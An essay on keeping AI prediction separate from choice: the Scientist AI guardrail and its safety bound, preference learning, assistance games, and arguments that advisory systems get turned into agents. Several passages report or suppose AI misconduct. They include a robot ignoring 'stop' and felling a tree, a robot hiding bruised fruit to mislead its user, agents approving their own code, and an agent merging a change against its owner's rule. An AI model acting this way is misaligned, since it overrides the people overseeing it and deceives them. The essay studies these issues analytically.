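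Ordinary code, which LawZero calls the scaffold, decides what to release. When several forecasts would each come true once published, as in the town that follows the crowd, the scaffold picks one by an explicit rule. It also contains a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much. The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the harm happens and the probability that it doesn't. If the risk is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

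Somebody has to write down what counts as harm and how much added risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis and is never a goal in training. It is still a small record of preferences, attached to an agent that enforces it. The estimator may want nothing, but the whole system acts on somebody's preferences, which are written down where other people can read and dispute them.

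### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues also try to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail in place would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. They prove that at every step of training

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

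Suppose the predictors that random initialization could produce are sorted into groups, each with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

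The proof takes only a few lines, so the result is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users before severe harm resulted. If each of these 10,000 errors were made by 1% of predictors, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

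Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration. Its weakest point is the assumption that errors are independent, which the theorem doesn't make. Errors in a neural network often share a cause, and a network that had learned to treat agreeing with the user as harmless might make all 10,000 errors for that reason. They accept that dangerous predictors could stop being rare if a network can vary widely in ways that produce the harmful errors without changing its training error.

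C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Nobody can compute C or R in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of error, but a failed search would not prove the claim.

The result also requires a neutral starting point and data that nobody has selected to steer the outcome. A predictor that matches the posterior is safe only if its guardrail is adequate over a whole deployment, since the tolerable risks of many individual answers could add up to an intolerable one. The theorem measures danger by what the data support, so it can miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. It also does not cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

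The guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues state in their abstract that the guarantee does not rule out using the predictor as part of an agent. Someone with a goal could ask it which of a thousand plans would work best, then carry out that plan.

### Objections to the Scientist AI

An honest training target may not be enough if the network's answers leave out things it has learned. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to report what it internally represents as true. For example, a network might represent that residents will hate the new flats but answer with what a consultant would write. LawZero's response is to make the system state its reasons in sentences and give each one a probability, and to penalize it in training when the reasons do not support the conclusion. Bengio (2025) argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive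 Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, though he granted that this does not fully solve the problem.

Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words, possibly including a hidden goal. They argue that such a goal could cause serious harm only by showing up in the explanations or by producing a large pattern of coordinated errors. This argument depends on the earlier claim that such patterns are rare, so it will not reassure anyone who doubts that claim.

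It is also hard to learn what causes what by reading alone. If parks with cafés have more visitors, the cafés may attract people, or busy parks may attract cafés, and the records may fit both explanations. An agent could open a café and count the visitors. The Scientist AI runs no experiments of its own, and Fornasiere and colleagues would have it average over both explanations when the data cannot separate them. Bengio and colleagues point out that people or explicit outside code can gather new information, and that the training data already include the results of many experiments. This answers the safety worry well, but it means the predictor will sometimes have to remain uncertain where an experimenter could find out.

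Even an accurate answer can be dangerous. Someone who asks how to cure a disease might receive a sound plan whose first step is to build a powerful agent. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues hope it might be enough to let users ask only for facts and to bar questions about the behaviour of agents, because asking what an expert chemist would do is a way to get the chemist's recipe.

The second restriction makes the system hard to use as a record of preferences. Whether residents would choose a park over flats is a question about how agents behave. A strict filter would block the very questions a planner needs to ask, so LawZero would have to give planners special access or design a narrower filter.

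### The economic case for adding preferences later

LawZero leaves preferences out of training for safety reasons. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that leaving them out can also make a predictor more useful. Like LawZero, he separates learning from choosing. The system learns probabilities, and the user then applies preferences to them.

Suppose a planner has to decide which building applications need a public hearing. Holding a hearing when nobody objects is a false alarm, with a loss of 1. Skipping one when residents do object is a miss, with a loss of 4. If the probability of objections is q, the expected loss is 1 − q for holding the hearing and 4q for skipping it. These are equal when q is 0.2, so she should hold a hearing whenever q is above 0.2. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of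 the two losses.

A developer who wants to leave these costs out of training can use a proper scoring rule, which favours honest reports. Two examples are squared error and log loss. Log loss gives a penalty of −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the reported probability.

To build the costs in, the developer could multiply the penalty by 4 in cases where residents object. This is a class-weighted loss, and it is not a proper scoring rule, because the report with the lowest expected penalty is now

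4q / (4q + 1 − q)

A true probability of 10% becomes a score of 31%, 20% becomes 50%, and 60% becomes 86%. If the planner holds a hearing whenever the score is above 50%, she makes the same decisions as someone who sees the true probabilities and uses a threshold of 20%. With perfect learning, building the preferences into the scores leads to the same decisions as building them into the threshold.

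Gans, like Fornasiere and colleagues, treats a class-weighted loss as a preference built into training. Fornasiere and colleagues avoid such a loss because it makes a predictor goal-directed. Gans is concerned that a predictor trained this way may learn less about the world.

Real learning takes data and computing power, and developers often add penalties that keep a model simple. Gans therefore assumes that training balances the benefit of sharper predictions against the resources and penalties involved in learning them. He also assumes that building in preferences reduces this benefit, and that of the predictions made with and without built-in preferences, one set is a blurred version of the other. In Theorem 1, he proves that under these conditions the predictor with built-in preferences produces the blurred set, whose probabilities have the same average but lie closer together.

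Suppose half of the applications have a 0.1 probability of objections and the other half have 0.6. If the predictor gives each application its own probability, the planner skips hearings for the first half, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per application, and holds them for the second half, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the predictor gives every application the average probability of 0.35, she holds a hearing for all of them, and her average loss rises from 0.4 to 0.65 × 1 = 0.65.

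The blurring can also be partial. If a tenth of each kind of application ends up in the wrong group, the probabilities become 0.15 and 0.55, and the average loss is 0.525. The table also shows what happens if the council later lowers the loss for a miss to 1, which moves the threshold to 0.5.

| Probabilities the planner sees | Average cost if a miss costs 4 | Average cost if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
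| 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 and 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 for every application | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Gans proves in Theorem 2 that this ordering holds for every decision in which a person minimizes expected cost, if the conditions of Theorem 1 are met. Someone with the sharper predictions can treat different cases differently, or alike if that works better. The blurred predictions sometimes do equally well, but never better. The planner can also change her costs without retraining the predictor, but no threshold can supply a distinction the predictor never learned.

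The assumption that built-in preferences reduce the benefit of learning is not always true. For class-weighted log loss, Gans shows that it holds at every probability only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and 0.25 meet this condition. Weights of 4 and 1 express the same preference, but by his formula they reward sharp predictions more than unweighted training does, and the argument then supports building the preference in. The result therefore depends on the overall scale of the weights as well as their ratio, which is why Gans compares losses only at a fixed scale.

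Gans has some empirical support. He builds on work by David Autor, Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who found that weighting a training objective by its usefulness can produce a predictor that is less useful even for that objective. He also proposes a test in which researchers could train a predictor both ways, calibrate the results, and check whether built-in preferences pulled the probabilities towards the average.

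### When people cannot use the probabilities

Theorem 2 assumes that the planner can turn a probability into the best decision without difficulty. Gans cites a study of radiologists who received probabilities from an AI system and knew that these were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. Radiologists using the AI did so badly that the researchers recommended giving many cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

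Gans models this by assuming that attention reduces users' utility in proportion to how much information they process. Users can either ignore the predictor or use its output as given. Theorem 3 gives the condition that reverses his main result. If both predictors are worth using, the one with built-in preferences is better when the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses.

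Suppose that half of the applications have a 0.1 probability of objections, a quarter have 0.5 and a quarter have 0.7. If each miss counts as a loss of 4, the planner should hold hearings for both of the higher groups. A predictor that merged those two groups into one at 0.6 would lead to the same decisions and the same average loss of 0.40, and the planner would have less to read. She is therefore better off with the merged groups if reading takes her any effort.

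This does not necessarily mean that the preferences belong in training. A developer could train the predictor without them and then show the planner only two labels, "hold a hearing" and "no hearing needed". Gans points out that a simple display like this can often save the same attention without losing anything the system has learned. His reversal therefore applies mainly when people have to use the output in its original form. But the labels hide which applications were close to the threshold, and whoever designs the display has in effect made the planner's decision.

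### Training on human feedback

Gans extends the argument to language models trained on human feedback. Developers adjust the language model so that answers with high scores from a reward model become more likely. A penalty keeps it close to the original model. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(score / λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take two answers that were equally likely at first and have scores of 0.9 and 0.6. If λ is 1, the better answer's probability rises to 57%. If λ is 0.1, it rises to 95%.

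This training helps when the scores are accurate and people keep wanting the same thing, and Gans proves that it never makes the average result worse under those conditions. It causes problems when users want different things. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for caution, while answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If helpfulness counts for 80% of the total, A wins by 0.80 to 0.58, and a model trained with λ at 0.05 would give A about 99% of the time. A user who put 80% of the weight on caution would value A at 0.50 and B at 0.82, but would almost never see B.

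Gans calls this loss a capability tax. Developers could avoid it by leaving the original model unchanged, generating several answers to each request, and using a separate scorer to pick one according to the user's own weights. This keeps the preferences out of the model that writes the answers, but the whole system still optimizes for them every time it picks an answer.

Gans's proof compares the trained model with an ideal system that always finds the best available answer. A real system would look at only a few candidates, and these might not include a cautious enough answer if the original model rarely wrote anything like B. Generating extra answers also takes time and computing power for every request. When it takes too much, Gans concludes that it can be better to train the preferences into the model.

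## The case for learning what people want while helping them

Gans and LawZero both have a system learn first and leave choosing until afterwards. Their critics object that a helper learns much of what it needs to know only after starting work. For example, someone cooking for a friend can ask halfway through whether she wants chillies, while a questionnaire she filled in last month would have had to cover every dish to include that question.

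An early plan for safe AI, described in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, had the same two stages. Researchers would first infer a reward function that represents human values from a huge database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximize that function. The first stage is called inverse reinforcement learning.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in this plan. First, a robot that adopted a person's reward function as its own would end up wanting coffee for itself after watching people in the morning. This can be fixed by giving the robot the fixed goal of maximizing the person's reward and letting it learn what that reward is. The second flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act efficiently, as if nobody were watching,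 but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach. A person would teach the robot more by showing it where she keeps the spare coffee and explaining what to do about a pot left on the hotplate, while the robot asks about the buttons and tries making a cup.

### The assistance game

Their alternative is a game with two players, a person and a robot. At the start, chance picks a state of the world and a parameter, θ, which stands for what the person wants. The person sees θ and the robot does not, although both know how likely each value was. At every step both players see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aH, aR; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The best pair of policies maximizes

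E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, aH_t, aR_t; θ) ]

which is the expected total reward, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in the formula pays the person for teaching or the robot for learning. They do both because it raises the reward they share.

The game still contains a record of preferences in the robot's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some best pair of policies depends only on this belief and the current state. They also show how to turn the two-player game into a planning problem for one decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ. A kitchen with 1,000 possible states and three possible wishes would have 3,000 hidden states. The robot updates its belief and acts on it in the same process, so an assistance game does not separate learning from choosing.

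Their example of teaching concerns office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially treats every value as equally likely. A person acting as if she were alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot would infer that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot infers that she values both about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own turn but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

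This example has a learning stage followed by an acting stage, so teaching can also help a two-stage design. Teaching only requires a person who knows how the machine will interpret what she does.

### One policy instead of two modules

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Rohin Shah explained on the TalkRL podcast, he and his colleagues made the general case against learning what people want in one stage and acting on it in another. Reward learning, as they define it, uses two modules. One interacts with the person and produces a guess about the reward function, possibly in the form of several candidates with probabilities. The other acts to maximize the expected reward according to that guess. In the assistance design, one policy does both jobs, and it gathers information about the person only when that should lead to better actions later.

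The distinction concerns how the finished system works, and developers could train either kind on people's comparisons of answers. Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which the person only communicates, and finishes before the robot starts work. An ideal assistance policy never does worse than an ideal two-stage one, because it could always behave the same way. This assumes that both systems plan perfectly with a correct model of the person.

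In Shah's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It cannot reach her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. Suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another hour, and Alice gets home at six. A two-stage robot that waits to ask her before starting will have the pie ready at eight. If it guesses, the pie can be ready at six, but there is only a one in three chance that it's the flavor she wants.

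Suppose an assistive robot must have a pie ready for Alice at seven but can't ask her which of three fillings she wants until six. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot makes the crust at five, then asks Alice at six and adds the filling she names. When it starts on the crust, its plan already includes asking her and using her answer. A module that only learns could not make the crust, while one that only acts could not plan for an answer it doesn't have yet.

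The second advantage is that the robot can ask only the questions that matter. Suppose the right pie is worth 10 to Alice and a wrong one is worth 4. Guessing among three equally likely fillings is worth 6 on average, so learning which one she wants is worth another 4. Shah imagines a household robot that asks what time she likes dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All these questions bear on her reward function, and a module that only learns that function cannot determine which ones will matter. A robot that is also planning its actions can put off the question about aliens until an invasion looks likely.

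The robot can also learn from what Alice does during the task. If she starts gathering ingredients while it is loading the dishwasher, it can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A two-stage robot could watch her bake one whole cake and then help with the next. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* notes that developers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training starts, when people are least sure what information would help.

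The difficulty is computation. The robot has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have, update all the probabilities whenever she acts, and plan for how they might change. This is easy with three fillings, but Shah described the general problem as intractable.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger problem in *AssistanceZero*. A person builds a house in Minecraft, a game made of cubic blocks, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The person sees the target house as a transparent overlay, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's moves. Here θ is the target house, with more than 10^400 possibilities. The person and the assistant both gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose a point for each wrong one, whoever makes it.

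The researchers started with PPO, a standard method that trains a network directly from rewards. The first assistant built none of the house, and the best version, after several adjustments, built 7%. An untrained assistant places most of its blocks incorrectly, so these assistants mainly learned not to build. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, which the researchers warned could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

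The paper's own algorithm uses one network with four outputs: the assistant's next action, the value of the current situation, the person's next action, and the probability of each type of block at each place in the target house. To choose a move, the algorithm simulates an action, samples a likely response from the person, updates its estimate of the house from that response, and adds up the predicted rewards. The plan therefore takes account of what the person's later moves will reveal, as the robot's plan for Alice's pie does. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's block changes from 200 to 158.

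This success came partly from separating goal prediction from action selection. The simulation still consults the goal predictor at every step, whereas a two-stage design would finish predicting before it began to plan. A developer could pause the game and read the predictions as a record of what the assistant's network has inferred about the house. The researchers also found that the trained network did just as well when it chose moves directly, without the simulation. A developer could still read the predictions then, but no explicit calculation would connect them to the next action.

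They compared the assistant with two others. A "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a builder's next moves and acted when it was confident, much like code autocomplete. A "fine-tuned" version then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table gives results with a simulated person, using a different model of the person from the first test.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's block changes | Share built by assistant |
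|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants, in a random order. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned assistant an average of 1.7, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it would break the others.

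These are good results for a problem of this size, but neither rival was a two-stage reward learner. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out full training on human feedback, because a single move to the left or right is hard to judge. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much the assistant gained from merging learning with choosing. The nearest evidence comes from a version without memory, which could see the half-built house but kept no history of the person's moves. It built about none of the house, compared with 25% for the version with memory, which suggests that most of the help depended on what the assistant learned during the task.

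It also depended on records people had made in advance. The target houses came from a collection of earlier players' buildings, and the best model of the person used 18 recorded sessions with five people. Assistants trained with models that treated people as nearly perfect builders did worst.

### A guarantee for repeated help

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. Suppose someone wants coffee on some mornings and tea or juice on others, but can signal only by pressing a red or a blue button. The assistant sees which button was pressed but not which drink the person wants. It brings a drink, then sees how much reward the two of them have earned. With two buttons, it can learn to bring at most two different drinks, so the pair must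 settle on which drinks to include and what each button means.

The paper measures success by assistance regret, defined as

α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (reward earned)

where α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair would have averaged 0.9 per round, the target is therefore about 0.57. Over T rounds, the algorithms keep the total regret from growing much faster than T^(3/4), so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on that average takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless two classes of computing problems that most experts think are different turn out to be the same. The difficulty lies in choosing a few responses that together serve as many wishes as possible.

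The person's algorithm changes its plan rarely, and the assistant's adapts quickly. The assistant runs a separate copy of a standard learning method for each button and updates only the copy for the button just pressed. It needs no belief about θ. For example, it learns which drink earns a high reward after the red button, but a reader could not tell from what it stores whether the person likes tea. Learning by helping can therefore work without producing a record of preferences that anyone else could use.

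The guarantee assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, that each round is a single exchange with a limited set of actions, and that the person follows the prescribed algorithm, which few people would do. It allows preferences to change from round to round, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. With three wishes and two buttons, an opponent who could pick each preference after studying the earlier rounds could hold the players to success in half the rounds, while the best fixed pair would have succeeded in at least two-thirds. Ordinary changes of mind need not work against the players in this way, but the guarantee still doesn't cover an assistant whose help changes what the person wants next.

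### When the machine is wrong about the person

Much of the appeal of assistance games for safety is that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a gardening robot thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice wants a tree gone. Felling it is worth 10 if she wants it gone and −10 if she doesn't, and leaving it is worth 0. Felling it at once is worth 2 on average. Telling her its plan first and stopping if she objects is worth 6 on average, provided she never makes a mistake.

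Whether the robot defers to Alice depends on its model of her. If the model assigns probability e to her giving the wrong answer, asking is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot calculates that it should fell the tree without asking when e is above 40%. If her actual error rate is 5%, asking would have been worth 5.5.

A mistake about Alice's possible reasons can do the same damage. Suppose the designers thought of shade and falling branches but not sentimental attachment, and the robot is 99% sure that she wants the tree gone. It correctly assumes that she errs 5% of the time. When she shouts "stop", the probability that she wants to keep the tree rises from 1% to only 16%, so the robot still calculates that it should fell the tree. If its model gave that wish zero probability, her shouting would not change the robot's estimate.

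One reply is to use a broader set of possible wishes and a better model of human error. That would fix both examples, but only if the designers knew what they had left out, and inferring preferences from behaviour is hard even when people don't change their minds. Another is to make the robot obey "stop" even when it calculates that another action would be better. This also protects the tree, but it does so by restoring a boundary between choosing and carrying out. De Peuter and Kaski keep that boundary throughout *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. Their assistant only gives advice, and the person remains the main decision-maker. A design can therefore merge learning with choosing and still leave every action to people.

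A different response is to stop inferring goals. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues describe a robot that wrongly infers that a person wants to go through door B, and propose one that instead tries to increase what the person is able to do. The second robot opens doors B and C, but ignores a door that is too small and another that leads to the same place as C. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends this approach to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The machine acts without any record of what the person wants. But extra options don't always help. For example, a well-stocked kitchen would be of little use to someone who wanted a finished dinner.

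People may also be learning what they like while the robot observes them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that sees a person's requests but not how satisfied she is with the results. Suppose her usual desk layout is worth 0.5 a day to her, and a new one is worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest. She tries the new layout on a bad day and goes back to the old one. A robot that treats her most frequent request as her settled preference will give her the old layout for ever, though it is worth 0.3 a day less on average than the new one. Chan and colleagues prove that this combination of robot and learner can settle permanently on the worse option.

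They also prove that a robot can avoid the trap by occasionally trying every option, less and less often, as long as the person most often requests whatever has worked best so far. A person who keeps an option after a success and switches after a failure does badly on her own. But if every result is either a success or a failure, a robot that knows this habit can infer each result from her requests and do as well as if it had seen the results itself. These findings support learning while helping, since a passive observer would never see her try the new layout again.

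A robot can have a reason to mislead someone even when its model is right. Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer apples or cherries, and the robot will later bake her a pie worth 10 if it has the right filling and 4 if not. She is about to take a piece of fruit, and the apples are bruised. If she sees the bruises, she will take cherries whatever she prefers, so the robot will learn nothing and the pie will be worth 7 on average. If the robot turns the bruises to the back, she will take her favourite, and the pie will be worth 10. Half the time she will get a bruised apple, which is worth 2 less to her than the cherries, so the average total is 9. The robot therefore hides the bruises because doing so is better for Alice on average.

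Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the reward depends on the person's real goal and not on feedback that a machine could win by fooling her. This removes the robot's incentive to look good, but it still has a reason to hide the bruises if asking Alice is slow or impossible, or if her choices are more informative than her answers. That reason disappears if she dislikes being tricked more than she values the better pie, but the robot can take this into account only if its model of her wishes includes that dislike.

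### What repeated rounds of questions can recover

A two-stage design can alternate between learning and acting, for example by spending ten steps on each in turn. Shah and colleagues call this interactive reward learning. It lets the robot use Alice's latest answer in its next pie and correct a mistake before repeating it. The robot might even bake the right pie today, if an acting round happened to end when the crust was ready. But Shah argued on TalkRL that this design still falls short because the modules do not communicate. The acting module does not account for the fact that its guess about what Alice wants will improve, so it has no reason to stop when the crust is ready and will put in the apples. In the next learning round, the learning module might ask about the colour of the house instead of the pie.

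People can make the missing connection between learning and choosing. Planners in Bowling Green could clear a riverfront site, which they would have to do for a park, flats or a stage, and then hold a second consultation about what to put there. They would know which decision came next and could write the questions to fit, while the software only recorded the answers. Keeping learning and choosing apart in the machine may therefore be only a small disadvantage for a few large, slow decisions. It is a much bigger one when decisions come quickly, because nobody could write a new questionnaire for each of the 1,500 steps that a single Minecraft session can last.

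Developers could also give the learning module a list of the plans under consideration and have it ask whichever question would most improve the choice between them. This would recover much of the advantage in relevance, but it would make the boundary less strict and the record narrower. If the software asked residents only about the two leading plans for the riverfront, their answers would help settle that choice but be of little use to a later planner working on buses or schools. A general consultation would include more questions that do not help with the current choice, but its record would have more uses.

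Reactions to help are harder to replace. A person can correct a wall that is too high only after someone has started to build it, although a mock-up that residents could edit would capture some of the same information. A mock-up can show people how a concert stage would look from their windows, but they might find out whether they can live with the noise only after the first summer of concerts.

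## The case that advisers will be turned into agents

A planner could accept that her software will learn about the noise a summer late and still leave every decision to people. Jaan Tallinn, Gwern and Stuart Armstrong have each given reasons to think that such restraint won't last. They mostly grant that engineers can build a system that recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out, but they doubt that its owners will keep it that way.

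The argument combines a technical claim and a social one. The technical claim is that separation makes a system less capable, because a system that only advises gets less done, or learns less, than one that acts. The social claim is that people will refuse to accept this loss. But the loss could be real without leading people to abandon separation. Counties hold public hearings, for example, even though the hearings slow down building projects.

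### A loop around the adviser

In Tallinn's argument, turning a predictor into an agent takes hardly any new technology. A short "master" program repeatedly queries the predictor for the best next move and makes it. In his emails with Karnofsky, Tallinn imagined one that kept querying the predictor about which data packets to send over the internet to best reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky agreed that the loop would probably be easy to add, but his main reply was that people would have little reason to do so. Google Maps, for example, doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the two, and he called connecting them "neither easy nor tempting". He expected people to wait until they were very confident that it was safe before connecting software to something that acts.

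Programmers have since built almost exactly this loop around language models. In a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the model itself only produces text, some of which is commands. An ordinary program runs each command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task is finished.

Agents of this kind now do a large share of programming. They usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code that somebody reviews before merging it into the main version. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents drafted 17% of the pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40%, or 110 million, in September. AI also generates 75% of Google's new production code, which engineers then approve, according to Blake's *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*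 (2026).

A coding agent edits files and runs tests in a separate copy of the code, so its pull request is still a recommendation that takes effect only when someone merges it. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Many programmers, then, no longer approve every step, but they still set the task and decide whether to use the result.

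Karnofsky's prediction about confidence has held up poorly in programming. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% worked in organisations with clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing them. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and benefits if reviewing looks difficult, but even much higher figures would fall short of the confidence Karnofsky had in mind.

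He could answer that a bad change to a program is usually easy to undo, so people can reasonably take the risk. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, an anonymous summary of Anthropic's data, gives this some support, reporting that 0.8% of tool calls (a model's uses of outside software) are irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. People who let an agent edit code might still refuse to let it do something they can't undo, such as demolishing a building.

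### What waiting for people costs

Gwern explains why the loop is tempting. His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which describes how much a whole process gains when one of its steps becomes faster. If that step takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and two hours for a person to review. An agent that writes ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 hours to 2.8, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even an agent that wrote instantly would raise the speed-up only to 5, because the two hours of review would remain. As the agent gets faster, the reviewer accounts for more of the delay, and the owner has more to gain by removing the reviewer. Gwern thinks owners may do so even if the agent's judgment is worse in some respects.

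Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured something close to this by comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using data from 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but had no statistically significant effect on how much work the firms finished. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

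These results support the economic form of the technical claim, because human review limited what the firms gained from faster coding. They do not show that the firms would have gained the full 30% by dropping review. The reviewers were asking for more corrections, and without those corrections the firms might have released more faulty code.

Gwern expects human checking to eventually become a liability, as it did in "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007 they were losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

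But chess has a fixed rule for deciding who has won, and there is no such rule for judging a riverfront plan. The chess example is therefore much more relevant to a planner's forecasts than to her statements of what the town wants. If she overrules a program because she thinks attendance will be low, she may well be less accurate than the program. But if she overrules it because residents would hate the noise, she may be supplying a preference that is missing from its record.

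Competition also creates pressure to remove people from decisions. Tallinn suggested that groups with rival systems would try to reduce how long their machines had to wait for people. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner to switch on such a system would probably win outright. So far the market looks more like what Tallinn described, since many firms use similar agents and each can gain by spending less time waiting for human input.

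People are checking agents' work less, but they still check it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that 87% of tool calls for simple tasks sent through Anthropic's programming interface have some form of human oversight, compared with 67% for complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Experienced users of Claude Code more often let it work without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

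In Kerner's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those same agents had written. People may also read some of that code. Where they don't, one system both proposes and approves the change, even though the two roles remain formally separate.

In programming, Gwern's prediction that people would prefer systems that act has come true, and his prediction that human approval would weaken has partly come true. Neither prediction has been tested much in other fields. Software engineering accounts for about half of the agent activity in the data that jc-aiwiki summarises, and code is unusually easy to test and to restore.

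Some owners also choose to keep the boundary despite the delay it causes. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a software project in which agents wrote most of the code. Grazier had given them a written rule never to merge a change, but an agent merged one on September 24. Four days later he replaced the rule with a server permission that blocks agents from merging, and as of mid-November no agent had merged anything since. The project still recorded 2,364 saved changes in its first 108 days. A founder working on his own product can accept some delay more easily than a firm with rivals, but the case shows that an owner can use agents heavily and still reserve the final step.

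### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. The argument starts from a simple proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and just answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and it doesn't show how large any advantage is.

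A system that chooses its own data can have a large advantage. Suppose a planner wants to find the highest rent, out of 1,000 possible rents, at which most residents would still accept flats. If the answers are consistent, a system that chooses each question based on the last answer can halve the range every time and finish in ten questions. A system that receives the answers in random order would need several hundred on average.

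Gwern finds similar choices at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to keep computing. A training program can choose examples or design the next network, and a robot can choose which movement to try. His clearest case is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. It reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never came up in those games.

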